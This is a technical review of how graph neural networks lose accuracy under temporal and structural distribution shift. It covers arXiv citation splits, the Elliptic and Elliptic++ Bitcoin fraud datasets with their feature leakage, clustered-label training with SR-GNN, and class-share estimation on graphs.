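The lower fraud rate could therefore account for the entire apparent collapse on web-fraud, and a rarer positive class could likewise account for all of the GCN's loss on tolokers-2. On artnet-exp the GCN scored below the minimum, so at least 2.6 of the 9.2 points it lost have another cause. GraphSAGE fell from 58.4 to 17.1 on tolokers-2, where its minimum is 32.2, so rarity can't easily explain the whole loss.

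The tolokers-2 results are noisy, since the temporal test set contains only about 250 banned workers and GraphSAGE's score had a standard deviation of 7.7 points between runs. Its average score even rose to 30.9 when training excluded the later workers. Differences in class shares don't affect comparisons between the two temporal tests. On web-fraud, both tests had the same sites and fraud rate, and hiding later sites lowered GAT's score from 16.5 to 12.0.

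### The arXiv network under a temporal split

*Open Graph Benchmark* introduced its temporal split of the arXiv graph in 2020 to match a practical use, in which moderators train a model on existing papers and apply it to new ones. It criticises earlier datasets that put 65% to 90% of their nodes in training, because this makes the shift between training and test nodes artificially small. *Rethinking Graph Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) still uses almost the same split, but it describes the training papers as dating from "prior to 2017", which, taken literally, would move the papers from 2017 into the test set.

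The GCN lost only 1.8 points on this split compared with a random split, and little of that loss seems specific to citations. Its accuracy fell from 73.0% on the 2018 papers to 71.7% on papers from 2019 onwards, while a plain network's fell further, from 57.7% to 55.5%. On a much larger citation graph in the same collection, a simplified GCN lost more than a plain network, falling from 66.5% to 63.3% while the plain network fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. The 2018 papers were also used to tune the models, so scores on them are slightly too high.

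Two later studies measured very different drops in accuracy on the same arXiv graph, using protocols that differ in several ways. Gui, Li and colleagues (2022), in *GOOD*, a benchmark covering several kinds of shift, found that a GCN's accuracy fell from 72.7% on papers from the training period to 71.1% on later ones. Wu, Nie and colleagues (2024) found that it fell from 59.9% to 45.8%.

| | Gui and colleagues | Wu, Nie and colleagues |
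|---|---|---|
| Training period | Apparently up to 2017 | 2005 to 2014 |
| Papers used for training | 57,073 | Half of those from the period |
| Latest test papers | 48,603, apparently from 2019 onwards | 2018 to 2020 |
| Papers used to choose the final model | Training period for the first score, 2018 for the second | Training period for both |
| Numbers per node in each hidden layer | 300 | At most 128 |
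| GCN on the training period | 72.7% | 59.9% |
| GCN on the latest papers | 71.1% | 45.8% |

The years for Gui and colleagues follow from the sizes of their groups, which match the proportions of the *Open Graph Benchmark* split.

The most obvious difference is the time between training and test. Wu, Nie and colleagues left a gap of four to six years, while Gui and colleagues left two or three. The intermediate results of the 2024 study support this explanation. Its GCN scored 56.3% on papers from 2014 to 2016, 53.5% on those from 2016 to 2018, and 45.8% on those from 2018 to 2020. The first loss, 3.6 points, is close to the loss in the other study. More than half of the total loss came in the last step, so accuracy did not fall at a steady rate that one could extrapolate from the first few years. GAT's accuracy fell in almost the same way, from 59.7% to 46.2%.

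The two GCNs differed by 13 points even on papers from their own training periods. A gap in time can't explain that difference, because both tests used randomly chosen papers from the same years as the training papers. The GCN in the 2024 study was narrower and learned from fewer papers. It trained on fewer than 45,500, because its training period ended three years earlier and half of the papers from that period went into training. The two studies also tuned and trained their models differently.

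The choice of validation papers made a small difference. When Gui and colleagues used papers from the training period to select the model for both tests, accuracy on the later papers was 70.6% instead of 71.1%, so the loss was 2.1 points instead of 1.6.

Another possible cause is a difference in whether the training graph included later papers. Gui and colleagues mark groups of nodes within one graph instead of splitting the graph itself, which implies that later papers stayed in it during training with only their labels hidden. Wu, Nie and colleagues define the task as predicting the missing labels of a given graph, but this doesn't establish which papers the graph contained during training. If it ended in 2014, older papers would have lacked their later citations, and the GCN would have had to process much larger neighbourhoods at test time. The *GraphLand* results suggest that this could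 lower the score by anywhere from zero to about ten points.

One could separate these causes by training the same GCN on equal numbers of papers up to 2014 and up to 2017, then testing both models on papers from 2019 onwards. Without such an experiment, the 14-point and 1.6-point losses are best treated as results for two different tasks. A moderator who retrains every two years should expect a loss closer to 1.6 points, while one who goes five years without retraining risks losing 14.

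Results from the 2024 study also suggest that the latest papers were not simply harder to classify. The study's method, CaNet, estimates hidden environments and uses the estimates to combine several sets of weights. Trained on the same papers as the ordinary GCN, the GCN version of CaNet scored 56.3% on papers from 2018 to 2020, 10.4 points higher than the ordinary GCN, but was only 1.5 points better on the training period. CaNet therefore avoided much of the ordinary GCN's loss using only the old labels. In the test by Gui and colleagues, where the loss was already small, the seven alternatives to ordinary training that fitted in memory all scored between 70.8% and 71.3%.

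## Does the graph still help detect fraud in later Bitcoin transactions?

Links between transactions seem to help a little, but flaws in Elliptic, the usual dataset for this question, leave the size of the benefit uncertain. In April 2026 Maganti concluded from Elliptic that the real links do more harm than random ones, but the evidence for this is weak. There is much stronger evidence that all models fail late in the test period.

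### The Elliptic dataset

Weber, Weidele and colleagues released the data in *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (2019), together with Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Each of the 203,769 nodes is a Bitcoin transaction, and each of the 234,355 links is a flow of money from one transaction to the next. A transaction is labeled illicit if its sender belongs to a category such as scams or ransomware, and licit if the sender is, for example, an exchange or a miner. The data contains 4,545 illicit and 42,019 licit transactions, and the rest have no label.

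The data consist of 49 time steps about two weeks apart. Each step contains transactions that took place within three hours of one another, and no links connect transactions in different steps. The standard split uses steps 1–34 for training and steps 35–49 for testing.

Weber and colleagues describe 94 of each transaction's 166 features as local and the other 72 as summaries of neighbouring transactions. A model without message passing therefore still receives information about direct neighbours.

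In the training steps, 11.6% of the labelled transactions are illicit. The share was still 11.1% at step 42, but a dark market closed at step 43 and the share dropped to 1.8%. It fell to 0.3% at step 46 and was back at 11.8% by step 49. Maganti attributes the drop to events in 2018 and 2019, but *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity* (Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues, 2026) dates the snapshots to between January 2016 and October 2017, so those events cannot have caused it.

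### One score for fifteen time steps

Most studies of Elliptic give a single F1 score for the illicit class. It combines precision, the share of flagged transactions that are illicit, with recall, the share of illicit transactions that the model flags:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the test steps contain 1,000 illicit transactions, 800 of them from before the market closed, which is roughly the proportion in Elliptic. A model catches 640 of the early ones and none of the later ones, and raises 40 false alarms, all before the closure. Its F1 is 0.86 before the closure and zero afterwards, but 0.76 over the whole test. Another model could also score 0.76 by being equally reliable throughout, so an investigator couldn't tell from the overall score whether a model still works after the closure.

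Maganti therefore recommends a separate score for each time step. The advice is sound, but Weber and colleagues had already plotted such scores in 2019. *Complementary Supervised and Self-Supervised Representations for Out-of-Distribution Graph Learning* (2026) trains on steps 7–11 and divides steps 17–49 into nine consecutive groups, so each score is based on more illicit transactions than a single time step would provide.

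Maganti's results for GraphSAGE show how much a single score can conceal.

| Time step | Illicit share | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 13.6% | 83.4% | 0.784 |
| 38 | 14.7% | 57.7% | 0.510 |
| 42 | 11.1% | 36.0% | 0.346 |
| 43 | 1.8% | 5.6% | 0.016 |
| 46 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.012 |
| 49 | 11.8% | 4.0% | 0.027 |

These figures are rough. Maganti's counts of labelled transactions by step add up to 14,650, but the test set has 16,670. The F1 scores for steps 35–42 average only 0.381, which is too low for the model that scored 0.689 overall, so they probably come from a weaker version of GraphSAGE.

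### A rarer class or a different one?

Maganti attributes the collapse to a change in class share, also known as prior shift or label shift. In its pure form, illicit transactions become rarer, but both illicit and licit transactions otherwise look the same as before. The odds that a flagged transaction is illicit then fall in proportion to the odds that any given transaction is illicit, as with the fraudulent websites in *GraphLand*. A model that catches 60% of illicit transactions and wrongly flags 1% of licit ones has an F1 of 0.72 when the illicit share is 11.6% and 0.24 when it is 0.3%.

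Recall, however, stays at 60% in this example. With the weights and threshold fixed, recall depends only on what illicit transactions look like, not how many there are. A change in class share alone therefore cannot explain why GraphSAGE's recall fell to a few percent. Adjusting the threshold to the lower share would make the model flag fewer transactions and reduce recall further.

The later illicit transactions were probably of a different kind from those in the training data. A drop in the share of illicit transactions can also change their ego-graphs, because those that remain may have more licit neighbours. But at step 49 the share was back to its training level, and recall was still only 4%.

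Maganti's evidence to the contrary is that the overall distribution of features changed little after step 42, but that measure combines licit and illicit transactions. If 2% of transactions are illicit, their features could change completely and the overall distribution would barely change.

A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, shows the same problem. In *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks*, Khaleghpour and McKinney (2026) trained one on steps 1–34. Its ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a random illicit transaction above a random licit one, fell from 0.977 on steps 35–41 to 0.853 on later steps. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on class share. Average precision does, but it fell from 0.925 to 0.537, and by the same rule it would have stayed above 0.86 if only the class share had changed. Khaleghpour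 and McKinney tuned the model on steps 35–41, which makes the scores on those steps somewhat too high, but hardly by enough to explain the drops.

Retraining did not solve the problem either. Weber and colleagues retrained a random forest after every test step, assuming investigators had found the true labels by then, and it still failed to detect new illicit transactions reliably after the closure. Maganti recommends regular retraining on recent labels, but this may need more illicit examples than these snapshots provide.

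### Random forests were ahead from the start

In Maganti's main experiment, the models were trained without any data from after step 34. The random forest had the highest F1, which Maganti presents as a reversal of earlier findings. The next table compares Maganti's scores with those of Weber and colleagues, both as Maganti quotes them and as they appear in their paper.

| Model | Weber and colleagues | As quoted by Maganti | Maganti's own result |
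|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.788 | 0.64 | 0.821 |
| GraphSAGE | – | – | 0.689 |
| GAT | – | – | 0.610 |
| Plain network | 0.653 | – | 0.549 |
| Logistic regression | 0.481 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GCN | 0.628 | 0.70 | 0.503 |

The quoted 0.70 is the score of a GCN with an extra connection that passes each transaction's own features directly to the output. The quoted 0.53 is the score of a logistic regression that also received the outputs of a GCN. The quoted 0.64 matches none of the four random forest scores in the original table, which range from 0.694 to 0.796.

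In both studies the random forest beat the plain network, which beat the GCN, so the correct figures show no reversal. Weber and colleagues stated in their abstract that the random forest was superior, and the review *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) repeated it. Maganti does add a useful comparison with GraphSAGE and GAT over ten training runs each.

One flaw in this experiment favoured the neural networks. Maganti used F1 on the test period to decide when to stop training them, so test labels influenced which version of each network was compared. The random forest did not have this advantage and still led by 13 points.

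### Why did training on the full graph lower the score?

Maganti also trained GraphSAGE on the full graph, including the test transactions but not their labels. Its F1 was 0.294, compared with 0.689 when training excluded those transactions. Recall was slightly higher, but precision fell from 0.71 to 0.18. The full-graph model flagged about 4,500 of the 16,670 test transactions, while the other model flagged about 1,000.

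Leakage normally makes scores too high. Here the model exposed to test data scored lower, so the experiment does not support the idea that leakage inflated earlier GNN results. Maganti lists those earlier results as 0.70 to 0.77 and classes them as full-graph training too, so 0.294 seems peculiar to this setup.

No link joins two time steps, as Maganti notes, so a message from step 40 could never reach a transaction in step 20 during full-graph training. The stricter training left out only links among test transactions. This conflicts with Maganti's explanation, in the same paper, that messages from test transactions contaminated the training transactions.

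That leaves batch normalisation, which this GraphSAGE applies after each of its three layers. About a third of all transactions come from the test steps, so they affect the averages it uses. But training can offset much of that effect, so it would be surprising if batch normalisation caused a loss of 39.5 points.

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give a further reason for doubt in *Normalisation and Initialisation Strategies for Graph Neural Networks in Blockchain Anomaly Detection*. They trained GraphSAGE on the full Elliptic graph with batch normalisation and tested it on the last ten time steps. The area under its precision–recall curve was 0.655, which is possible only if some threshold gives an F1 of at least 0.51. Their model had different settings and a shorter test period, but the result shows that full-graph training with batch normalisation does not always lead to an F1 as low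 as 0.29.

A simple check would be to repeat Maganti's comparison without batch normalisation. On disconnected time steps, the two kinds of training would then be mathematically the same, apart from random effects such as dropout. Any large gap that remained would have to come from another difference between the runs.

### Were shuffled links better than real ones?

In Maganti's test, GraphSAGE had an F1 score of 0.290 when trained with the real links, 0.380 with the same number of random links, and 0.316 with no links.

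Maganti describes this test as inductive, but the score with real links, 0.290, doesn't fit. Under the strict protocol it should be about 0.689. It almost exactly matches the score from full-graph training, and so do the precision (0.180 against 0.182) and the ROC-AUC (0.847 against 0.846). The test therefore probably used the full graph.

The version without links also scored poorly, at 0.316. Links cannot explain that score, so something else in this setup must have lowered all three. Because all three models are failing for an unknown reason, differences of a few points between them are weak evidence about whether links help a model that works.

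Shuffling the links may also have changed more than Maganti intended. If it ignored time steps, as the description "random endpoints" suggests, about 44% of the new links joined a training-period transaction to a test-period one, and the real graph has no such links. A model using the shuffled graph could average features across periods, which might have helped it for reasons unrelated to who paid whom. A fairer test would shuffle links within each time step.

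In a better test from the same paper, Maganti used the strict protocol to train two versions of GraphSAGE with the same size and settings, one with links and one without. Maganti then gave a random forest the internal descriptions that each version had learned. The forest scored 0.684 with the linked version's descriptions and 0.649 with the other version's. When the forest also received the original features, the scores were 0.699 and 0.680. Real links therefore raised the score by about 0.02 to 0.04.

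The forest had the highest score of all, 0.823, when it used only the original features. Maganti suggests that the learned descriptions crowded out better features. Overfitting may also be a reason. The networks reached an F1 of 0.97 or more on the training transactions, so the forest would have been trained on descriptions that were far more reliable for those transactions than for later ones. Weber and colleagues had found that the same kind of combination raised the score slightly, from 0.788 to 0.796.

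### Features from the future

All of these comparisons use Elliptic's supplied features, which contain information from after the test period. Elliptic had not published the features' exact definitions, but Šafář and colleagues recovered most of them by matching the transactions to the public Bitcoin ledger and recalculating the values.

Only 21 of the 94 "local" features describe the transaction alone. Most of the others are totals for the Bitcoin addresses involved, such as the amount each address had received or the number of transactions it had made. Elliptic computed these totals once, about 87,000 blocks after the last test step, which is about 20 months at roughly ten minutes a block. The features of a payment from January 2016 therefore partly describe what its addresses did up to 2019.

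A detector in use could not have these numbers, because they depend on later payments. If an address makes its first payment today and 500 more over the next year, the dataset would give today's payment a feature based on all 501. If scam addresses tend to stop after a few payments, a model can learn to recognise them by the absence of later ones.

The totals also link the training and test sets. An address that appears in both contributes the same values each time, and Elliptic based each transaction's label on who owned its input addresses. A model can therefore use the totals to identify an address from the training set and predict the same label again. Hiding later transactions during training does not prevent this, because the totals are already in the training features.

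Maganti's protocol therefore still has leakage, and the leak may affect some models more than others. In Maganti's random forest, the local features accounted for 82% of the total importance, and most of those features are address totals. Decision trees are good at picking out exact combinations of values, so the forest may have gained more than the GNNs did. Šafář and colleagues did not measure how much the leak raises any score.

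Elliptic also rescaled every feature using the mean and spread of the whole dataset, including the test steps. Maganti tried to measure this effect by rescaling with training data only, and the random forest's F1 changed by 0.003. But a random forest splits each feature at a threshold, so rescaling should barely affect it, and this result can't be used to judge the effect on the neural networks.

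### The re-evaluation of Elliptic++

*Demystifying Fraudulent Transactions and Illicit Nodes in the Bitcoin Network* (Elmougy and Liu, 2023) extended the Elliptic data to addresses in the Elliptic++ dataset. The dataset has about 265,000 labelled addresses, 5.4% of them illicit. Each address has 55 features that summarise what it did within the Elliptic transactions. The paper's random forest reached an F1 of 0.845.

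*Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics* (Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen, November 2026) showed that this score depends on how the data are divided. The original test selects 70% of the addresses by their position in the file, not by date. Liang and colleagues instead trained on addresses that first appeared in steps 1–34 and tested on those that appeared later. They then rebuilt the training addresses' features to exclude any activity after step 34.

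| Model | Original split, original features | Split by time, original features | Split by time, rebuilt features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.257 | 0.291 |
| Logistic regression | 0.110 | 0.288 | 0.285 |

Almost all of the drop came from changing the split. The illicit share was nearly the same in both periods, 5.4% and 5.3%, so it does not explain the drop. Removing future information from the features changed the values for only 1.45% of training addresses, because most addresses were active too briefly to have any future information. After this removal, the forest's score rose by 0.034, about one standard deviation between training runs.

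Liang and colleagues attribute the difference between 0.846 and 0.291 to leakage. Shift also contributes, since the later addresses come from a period that includes the closure of the dark market. At best, the original score shows how well a model can fill in missing labels among addresses from the same months.

### What is left of the comparison

Both re-evaluations support the conclusion that models that are good at finding illicit activity from the period they were trained on do much worse on later activity. This holds for transactions and addresses, with and without message passing, and even with features that give the models an unfair advantage.

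The random forest's lead over GNNs is less certain. It has held on Elliptic since 2019, but only with the leaky features. On Elliptic++, the forest had beaten logistic regression by more than 70 points, but that lead vanished when the data were split by time. Liang and colleagues didn't test a GNN there, so nobody knows whether one would have done better.

The links' contribution is also unclear. Weber and colleagues found that the 72 summaries of neighbouring transactions raised the random forest's F1 from 0.694 to 0.788, a much larger gain than message passing has shown. Some of that gain may be leakage too, because the summaries include later transactions that spent the money. Khaleghpour and McKinney added simple measures of a transaction's position in the graph, calculated using only links up to its own time step, and average precision stayed at 0.537. Used alone, those measures scored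 0.049, barely above the 0.046 expected from a random ranking.

Elliptic's snapshots limit what a GNN can do. Each covers less than three hours, so most of the earlier payments that an investigator would trace are missing, and the average transaction has only 2.3 neighbours. Šafář and colleagues have released a tool that collects the neighbourhood up to a chosen number of steps and calculates address totals as they stood at the time of each transaction. They also recommend that no address appear in both the training and test sets. Training a random forest and a GNN on such data, with real links and with links shuffled within each period, would show whether the graph still helps detect fraud in later transactions, which can't be determined from Elliptic.

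## What happens when labels come from only one part of the graph?

A GNN trained on labels from one part of a graph is less accurate elsewhere, even if every node dates from the same period. In one experiment on three citation graphs, a GCN's accuracy on the same test papers was 8 to 19 percentage points lower when its training labels came in clusters instead of at random.

### Why labels are rarely a random sample

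*Robust Graph Neural Networks* (Perozzi and Zhu, 2022) points out that every node in standard academic datasets already has a label, so researchers can easily draw training nodes at random. In practice, someone has to choose which nodes to label. *Shift-Robust GNNs* (Zhu, Ponomareva and colleagues, 2021) describes fixed rules that select similar nodes, analysts who pick cases by experience, and labels that arrive late. In spam detection, labeling accounts at random would also be wasteful. If one account in 200 is abusive, labeling 1,000 random accounts would find only about five abusers.

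Popular items often get labels first. *Open Graph Benchmark* imitates this with a graph of 2.4 million Amazon products. Links join products that customers buy together, and each product's label is one of 47 categories. The benchmark uses the 8% of products with the best sales rank for training, the next 2% for validation and the remaining 90% for testing. GraphSAGE classified 78.5% of the test products correctly, compared with 88.2% on a random split of the same sizes.

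Little of this gap can come from obscure products being harder to classify. In the random test, the model classified 88.2% of all products correctly. Even if it got the most popular 10% entirely right, it must have got about 86.9% of the others right. Harder products therefore account for at most 1.3 of the 9.7 lost points, and training only on best-sellers accounts for at least 8.4. A similar loss occurs without links. A plain network that used only the product descriptions fell from 75.5% on the validation products to 61.1% on the test products, about as far as GraphSAGE did.

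Labels can also cluster because of how people collect data. A web crawler follows links from pages it already has, and a researcher who downloads data from a social network finds new users among the friends of known ones.

### Training on clusters of neighbours

To study clustered labels, Zhu and colleagues needed a way to produce them on graphs where every label is known. They used personalised PageRank, which scores nodes by how often a random walk visits them if the walk keeps returning to one starting node. In their main experiments the walk returned with probability 0.1 at each step. The sampler works as follows:

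1. Set the number of training nodes for each class.
2. Pick a random node of the class as a seed, and score the nodes around it.
3. If at least 100 nodes have a non-zero score, add the seed and those of the top 100 that share its class.
4. Repeat with new seeds until the class has enough training nodes.

The comparison model was trained on randomly chosen nodes and evaluated on the same test set. Any difference in a GCN's accuracy must therefore come from the choice of training nodes, not from harder test nodes. The next table gives accuracy on five graphs. CiteSeer is another citation graph, and Reddit is a dense graph of 232,965 posts. APPNP is a GNN that first processes each node's features with an ordinary neural network and then averages the results, using personalised PageRank scores as weights. SR-GNN is the remedy Zhu and colleagues propose.

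| Model and labels | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | arXiv, 1% labelled | Reddit, 1% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, random | 80.8% | 70.3% | 79.8% | 66.0% | 93.8% |
| GCN, clustered | 67.6% | 62.7% | 60.6% | 59.3% | 89.7% |
| GAT, clustered | 58.4% | 58.0% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 80.5% |
| APPNP, clustered | 71.3% | 63.4% | 63.4% | 59.8% | 88.4% |
| Plain network, clustered | 49.7% | 55.1% | 51.3% | 45.5% | 46.6% |
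| SR-GNN, clustered | 73.5% | 67.1% | 71.3% | 61.6% | 91.5% |

Choosing the labelled nodes at random improved accuracy more than labelling additional nodes in clusters. With 5% of the arXiv papers labelled in clusters, the GCN reached 65.3% accuracy, slightly below the 66.0% it reached with 1% labelled at random. On Reddit, the corresponding accuracies were 90.9% and 93.8%.

Zhu and colleagues did not train the plain network on labels from randomly chosen nodes, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the loss depends on links. In 2018, Shchur and colleagues trained a plain network on 20 random Cora papers per class, and it was 58.2% accurate. By that rough comparison, clustered labels lowered accuracy on Cora by about 8 points for the plain network and 13 for the GCN. This suggests that much of the loss comes from labeled nodes having atypical features, and that message passing adds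 to it.

### How SR-GNN works

SR-GNN is a two-part method that corrects for the bias in the labelled nodes by using the unlabelled ones, which are available in the transductive setting.

The first is a penalty on the distance between the labelled nodes and the graph as a whole. During training, SR-GNN draws as many random nodes as there are training nodes and computes the GNN's internal descriptions of both groups. It then measures how far apart the two sets of descriptions are. If each number in a description lies between a and b, the distance is

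d = ‖difference in means‖/(b − a) + Σ ‖difference in k-th central moments‖/(b − a)ᵏ

where k runs from 2 to 5. The second central moment is the variance, and the higher ones describe the shape of the distribution. Suppose each description is a single number between 0 and 1, the two training nodes have 0.2 and 0.4, and the two random nodes have 0.3 and 0.9. The means differ by 0.3, the variances by 0.08 and the fourth moments by 0.008, while the third and fifth moments are all zero. The distance is therefore 0.388. Training adds this distance to the ordinary error, which pushes the GNN towards descriptions that look similar for both groups.

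The penalty affects only the parts of the model that training can change. In APPNP, the averaging over the graph comes last and has fixed weights, so the second part of SR-GNN reweights the training nodes. Suppose eight of ten training nodes come from one region and two from another, while a random sample would be split evenly between them. Weighting each of the eight by 0.625 and each of the two by 2.5 gives the regions equal influence. SR-GNN does this without defined regions by comparing the nodes' personalised PageRank scores and choosing weights that bring the weighted training nodes as close as possible to the random sample. Each weight must be at least 0.2, so that a few nodes don't dominate, and each class keeps its original total weight.

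The complete quantity to minimise is

(1/M) · Σ βᵢ · ℓ(prediction for node i, yᵢ) + λ · d

where M is the number of training nodes, βᵢ the weight of node i, and λ the strength of the penalty, set to 1.

On PubMed, where clustered labels reduced accuracy most, the penalty alone raised APPNP's accuracy from 63.4% to 69.4%, reweighting alone raised it to 66.4%, and the two together raised it to 71.3%. Zhu and colleagues state that SR-GNN removes at least 40% of the GCN's accuracy loss on the three smaller citation graphs. But part of that gain comes from using APPNP, which already did better than the GCN on clustered labels. Adding the penalty to the GCN itself recovered 2.0 of the 13.2 points lost on Cora, 2.0 of 7.6 on CiteSeer and 6.4 of 19.2 on PubMed, or between 15% and 33% of the loss.

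The method also relies on Zhu and colleagues' assumption that nodes with the same description have the same chance of each label in both groups, which may not hold in the spam example. Under this assumption, if the penalty makes the two distributions of descriptions equal, the class shares must be equal too. Suppose half of the labelled accounts are abusive, compared with 1% of all accounts. The two groups should then have different descriptions, and forcing them to match would make abusive and honest accounts harder to tell apart. None of the five graphs has a rare abusive class to test this on.

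### Three ways to split a graph by its structure

Zhu and colleagues changed the training nodes and kept the test nodes fixed. In *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts*, Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2023) instead scored every node on a structural property and treated the higher-scoring half as in-distribution (ID) and the rest as out-of-distribution (OOD). In a graph of 1,000 nodes, the ID half is split at random into 300 training, 100 validation and 100 test nodes. The 100 OOD nodes with the highest scores form a second validation set, and the other 400 form the OOD test set.

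The popularity split uses PageRank, the measure that Google's founders devised to rank web pages. A walker follows a random link with probability 1 − α and otherwise jumps to a node chosen with probabilities p. A node's PageRank πᵢ is the share of time the walker spends there:

πᵢ = (1 − α) · Σ πⱼ/dⱼ + α · pᵢ

The sum runs over the neighbours j of node i, and dⱼ is the degree of j. In ordinary PageRank, a jump is equally likely to land on any node, so pᵢ = 1/n in a graph of n nodes. The locality split uses the personalised version, in which every jump returns the walker to the same node. Bazhenov and colleagues choose the node with the highest PageRank, so the ID half is a region around the most popular node.

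The density split uses the clustering coefficient, which is the share of possible links among a node's neighbours that exist:

cᵢ = 2γᵢ / (dᵢ(dᵢ − 1))

where γᵢ is the number of links among the neighbours of node i. Nodes with a single neighbour count as zero.

An invented graph of eight nodes shows how the splits differ. Node A is a hub. Its neighbours B and C have no other links, and its neighbour D connects it to a tightly linked group of four nodes, E, F, G and H. The scores use α = 0.2.

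| Node | Neighbours | PageRank | Personalised PageRank from A | Clustering coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 0.195 | 0.446 | 0 |
| B | A | 0.077 | 0.119 | 0 |
| C | A | 0.077 | 0.119 | 0 |
| D | A, E | 0.116 | 0.139 | 0 |
| E | D, F, G | 0.148 | 0.077 | 0.33 |
| F | E, G, H | 0.143 | 0.039 | 0.67 |
| G | E, F, H | 0.143 | 0.039 | 0.67 |
| H | F, G | 0.101 | 0.021 | 1 |

The in-distribution (ID) half contains A, E, F and G when the nodes are split by popularity; A, B, C and D when they are split by locality; and E, F, G and H when they are split by density. Under the popularity split, the model therefore trains on nodes from both ends of the graph, while the locality split leaves one end without labels.

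### How much accuracy each split costs

Bazhenov and colleagues also used these splits to rank remedies and to test whether a model's confidence reveals a shift. The losses below are for a three-layer GCN with ordinary training, given as percentages of its in-distribution (ID) accuracy. On Amazon Photo, for example, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 64.7% under the locality split, a loss of 29.0 points, or 30.9%.

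| Graph | Popularity | Locality | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Computer | 10.0% | 22.0% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Photo | 8.5% | 30.9% | 3.6% |
| Coauthor CS | 3.1% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Coauthor Physics | 3.4% | 4.8% | 1.4% |
| CoraML | 3.9% | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| CiteSeer | 0.0% | 26.5% | 8.4% |
| PubMed | 3.2% | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| Amazon products (*Open Graph Benchmark*) | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Average | 4.4% | 13.6% | 5.5% |

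Losses from locality varied widely around the average, with losses of 15% to 31% on four graphs and less than 6% on the other four. On Coauthor CS, a graph that links researchers who have written papers together, locality was the mildest of the three shifts.

### Why locality hurts most

The region around one node can leave out whole classes. In the three graphs that Bazhenov and colleagues examined in detail, the popularity split barely changed the class proportions, while the locality split changed some of them greatly. Suppose a class has 1,000 products and only 20 are in the in-distribution half. Three fifths of that half is used for training, so the model learns the class from about 12 products and is tested on hundreds of others.

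Distance matters too. Under the locality split, the OOD nodes were almost twice as far from one another as the ID nodes, so they cover much more of the graph than the training region does. Popular nodes are more spread out, and many obscure nodes have a popular node nearby. This fits Ma and colleagues' finding that distance from the training nodes predicts accuracy better than degree does. Their theory also suggests that a training node close to many test nodes can bias predictions towards its own class, which could be a problem if hubs are labelled first.

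When Bazhenov and colleagues enlarged the in-distribution part of the graph, the drop in accuracy from the locality shift almost disappeared, but the drops from the popularity and density shifts did not shrink in the same way.

| Share of nodes in the ID part | Popularity | Locality | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.4% | 13.6% | 5.5% |
| 70% | 3.3% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 90% | 6.4% | 1.0% | 10.6% |

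At 90%, the OOD nodes are the most remote in the graph, yet in four of the eight graphs the model was more accurate on them than on the ID nodes. Remote nodes are therefore not especially hard to classify once the training labels cover most of the graph.

### Harder nodes or shifted ones?

As with the temporal splits, part of each loss could come from harder test nodes. On Amazon Photo, the density results limit how large that part can be. The GCN trained for the density split had as many labels as the one for the locality split, and it misclassified 5.4% of the ID test products and 8.8% of the OOD ones, or about 7% of the graph. Even if all these errors fell among the products in the locality split's OOD test, which make up 40% of the graph, accuracy on those products would still be about 82%. The GCN trained on one region reached only 64.7% on them, so at least 17 of the 29 points it lost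 came from the location of its labels.

The same calculation is not possible for CiteSeer, but differences in difficulty probably explain part of the loss there. The GCN scored 77.6% on the ID test of the locality split, compared with 72.4% and 73.8% for the other two splits, so papers around the hub seem to be easier than average. Difficulty probably also explains part of the largest density loss, 17.1% on CoraML. The GCN scored 93.3% on CoraML papers in dense neighbourhoods, against about 85% on the ID tests of the other splits, probably because papers that cite one another in tight groups are easy to classify.

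Losses on the popularity split are the most likely to reflect the difficulty of the nodes themselves, because nodes with low PageRank usually have few neighbours, and retraining could not fully make up for this in the block model. *Investigating and Mitigating Degree-Related Biases in Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) reports that a GCN's error rate drops steeply as degree rises from its lowest values, but also that low-degree nodes less often have a labelled neighbour. So even here, the losses could come from either the nodes' difficulty or the choice of labels. *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias* (2024) reviews 38 papers and concludes that their explanations of degree bias often lack rigorous tests and sometimes contradict one another. To find the cause for any of the three splits, one can train a second model on labels from randomly chosen nodes and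 test both models on the same nodes, as Zhu and colleagues did.

### Estimating class shares in one neighbourhood

Sometimes the goal is to estimate the share of nodes in each class rather than label each node, as when a pollster wants to know how many people in a social network support a party. Counting a classifier's predictions gives a biased answer, and the usual correction uses the classifier's error rates on labelled data. If the classifier recognises 90% of supporters and mistakes 10% of other people for supporters, the predicted share is p = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), where q is the true share, and the pollster can solve for q.

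*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (Damke and Hüllermeier, 2025) shows why this correction can fail when the people to be counted come from one neighbourhood. The correction assumes that the classifier's error rates are the same there as in the labelled data. Suppose a neighbourhood has 70 supporters and 30 others. The classifier still recognises 90% of the supporters, but it mistakes 60% of the others for supporters instead of 10%, because most of their friends are supporters. It therefore predicts 63 + 18 = 81 supporters. The correction changes this to (0.81 − 0.1)/0.8, or 89%, which is further from the true 70% than the uncorrected 81%.

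Their remedy is to estimate the error rates mainly from labelled nodes close to the neighbourhood. Each labelled node gets a weight ρ, its average closeness to the sampled nodes, for example by personalised PageRank. The share of class i that the classifier assigns to class j is then

(total ρ of labelled nodes of class i with prediction j) / (total ρ of labelled nodes of class i)

In the example, this would bring the estimated rate of false supporters nearer to 60% and the corrected share nearer to 70%.

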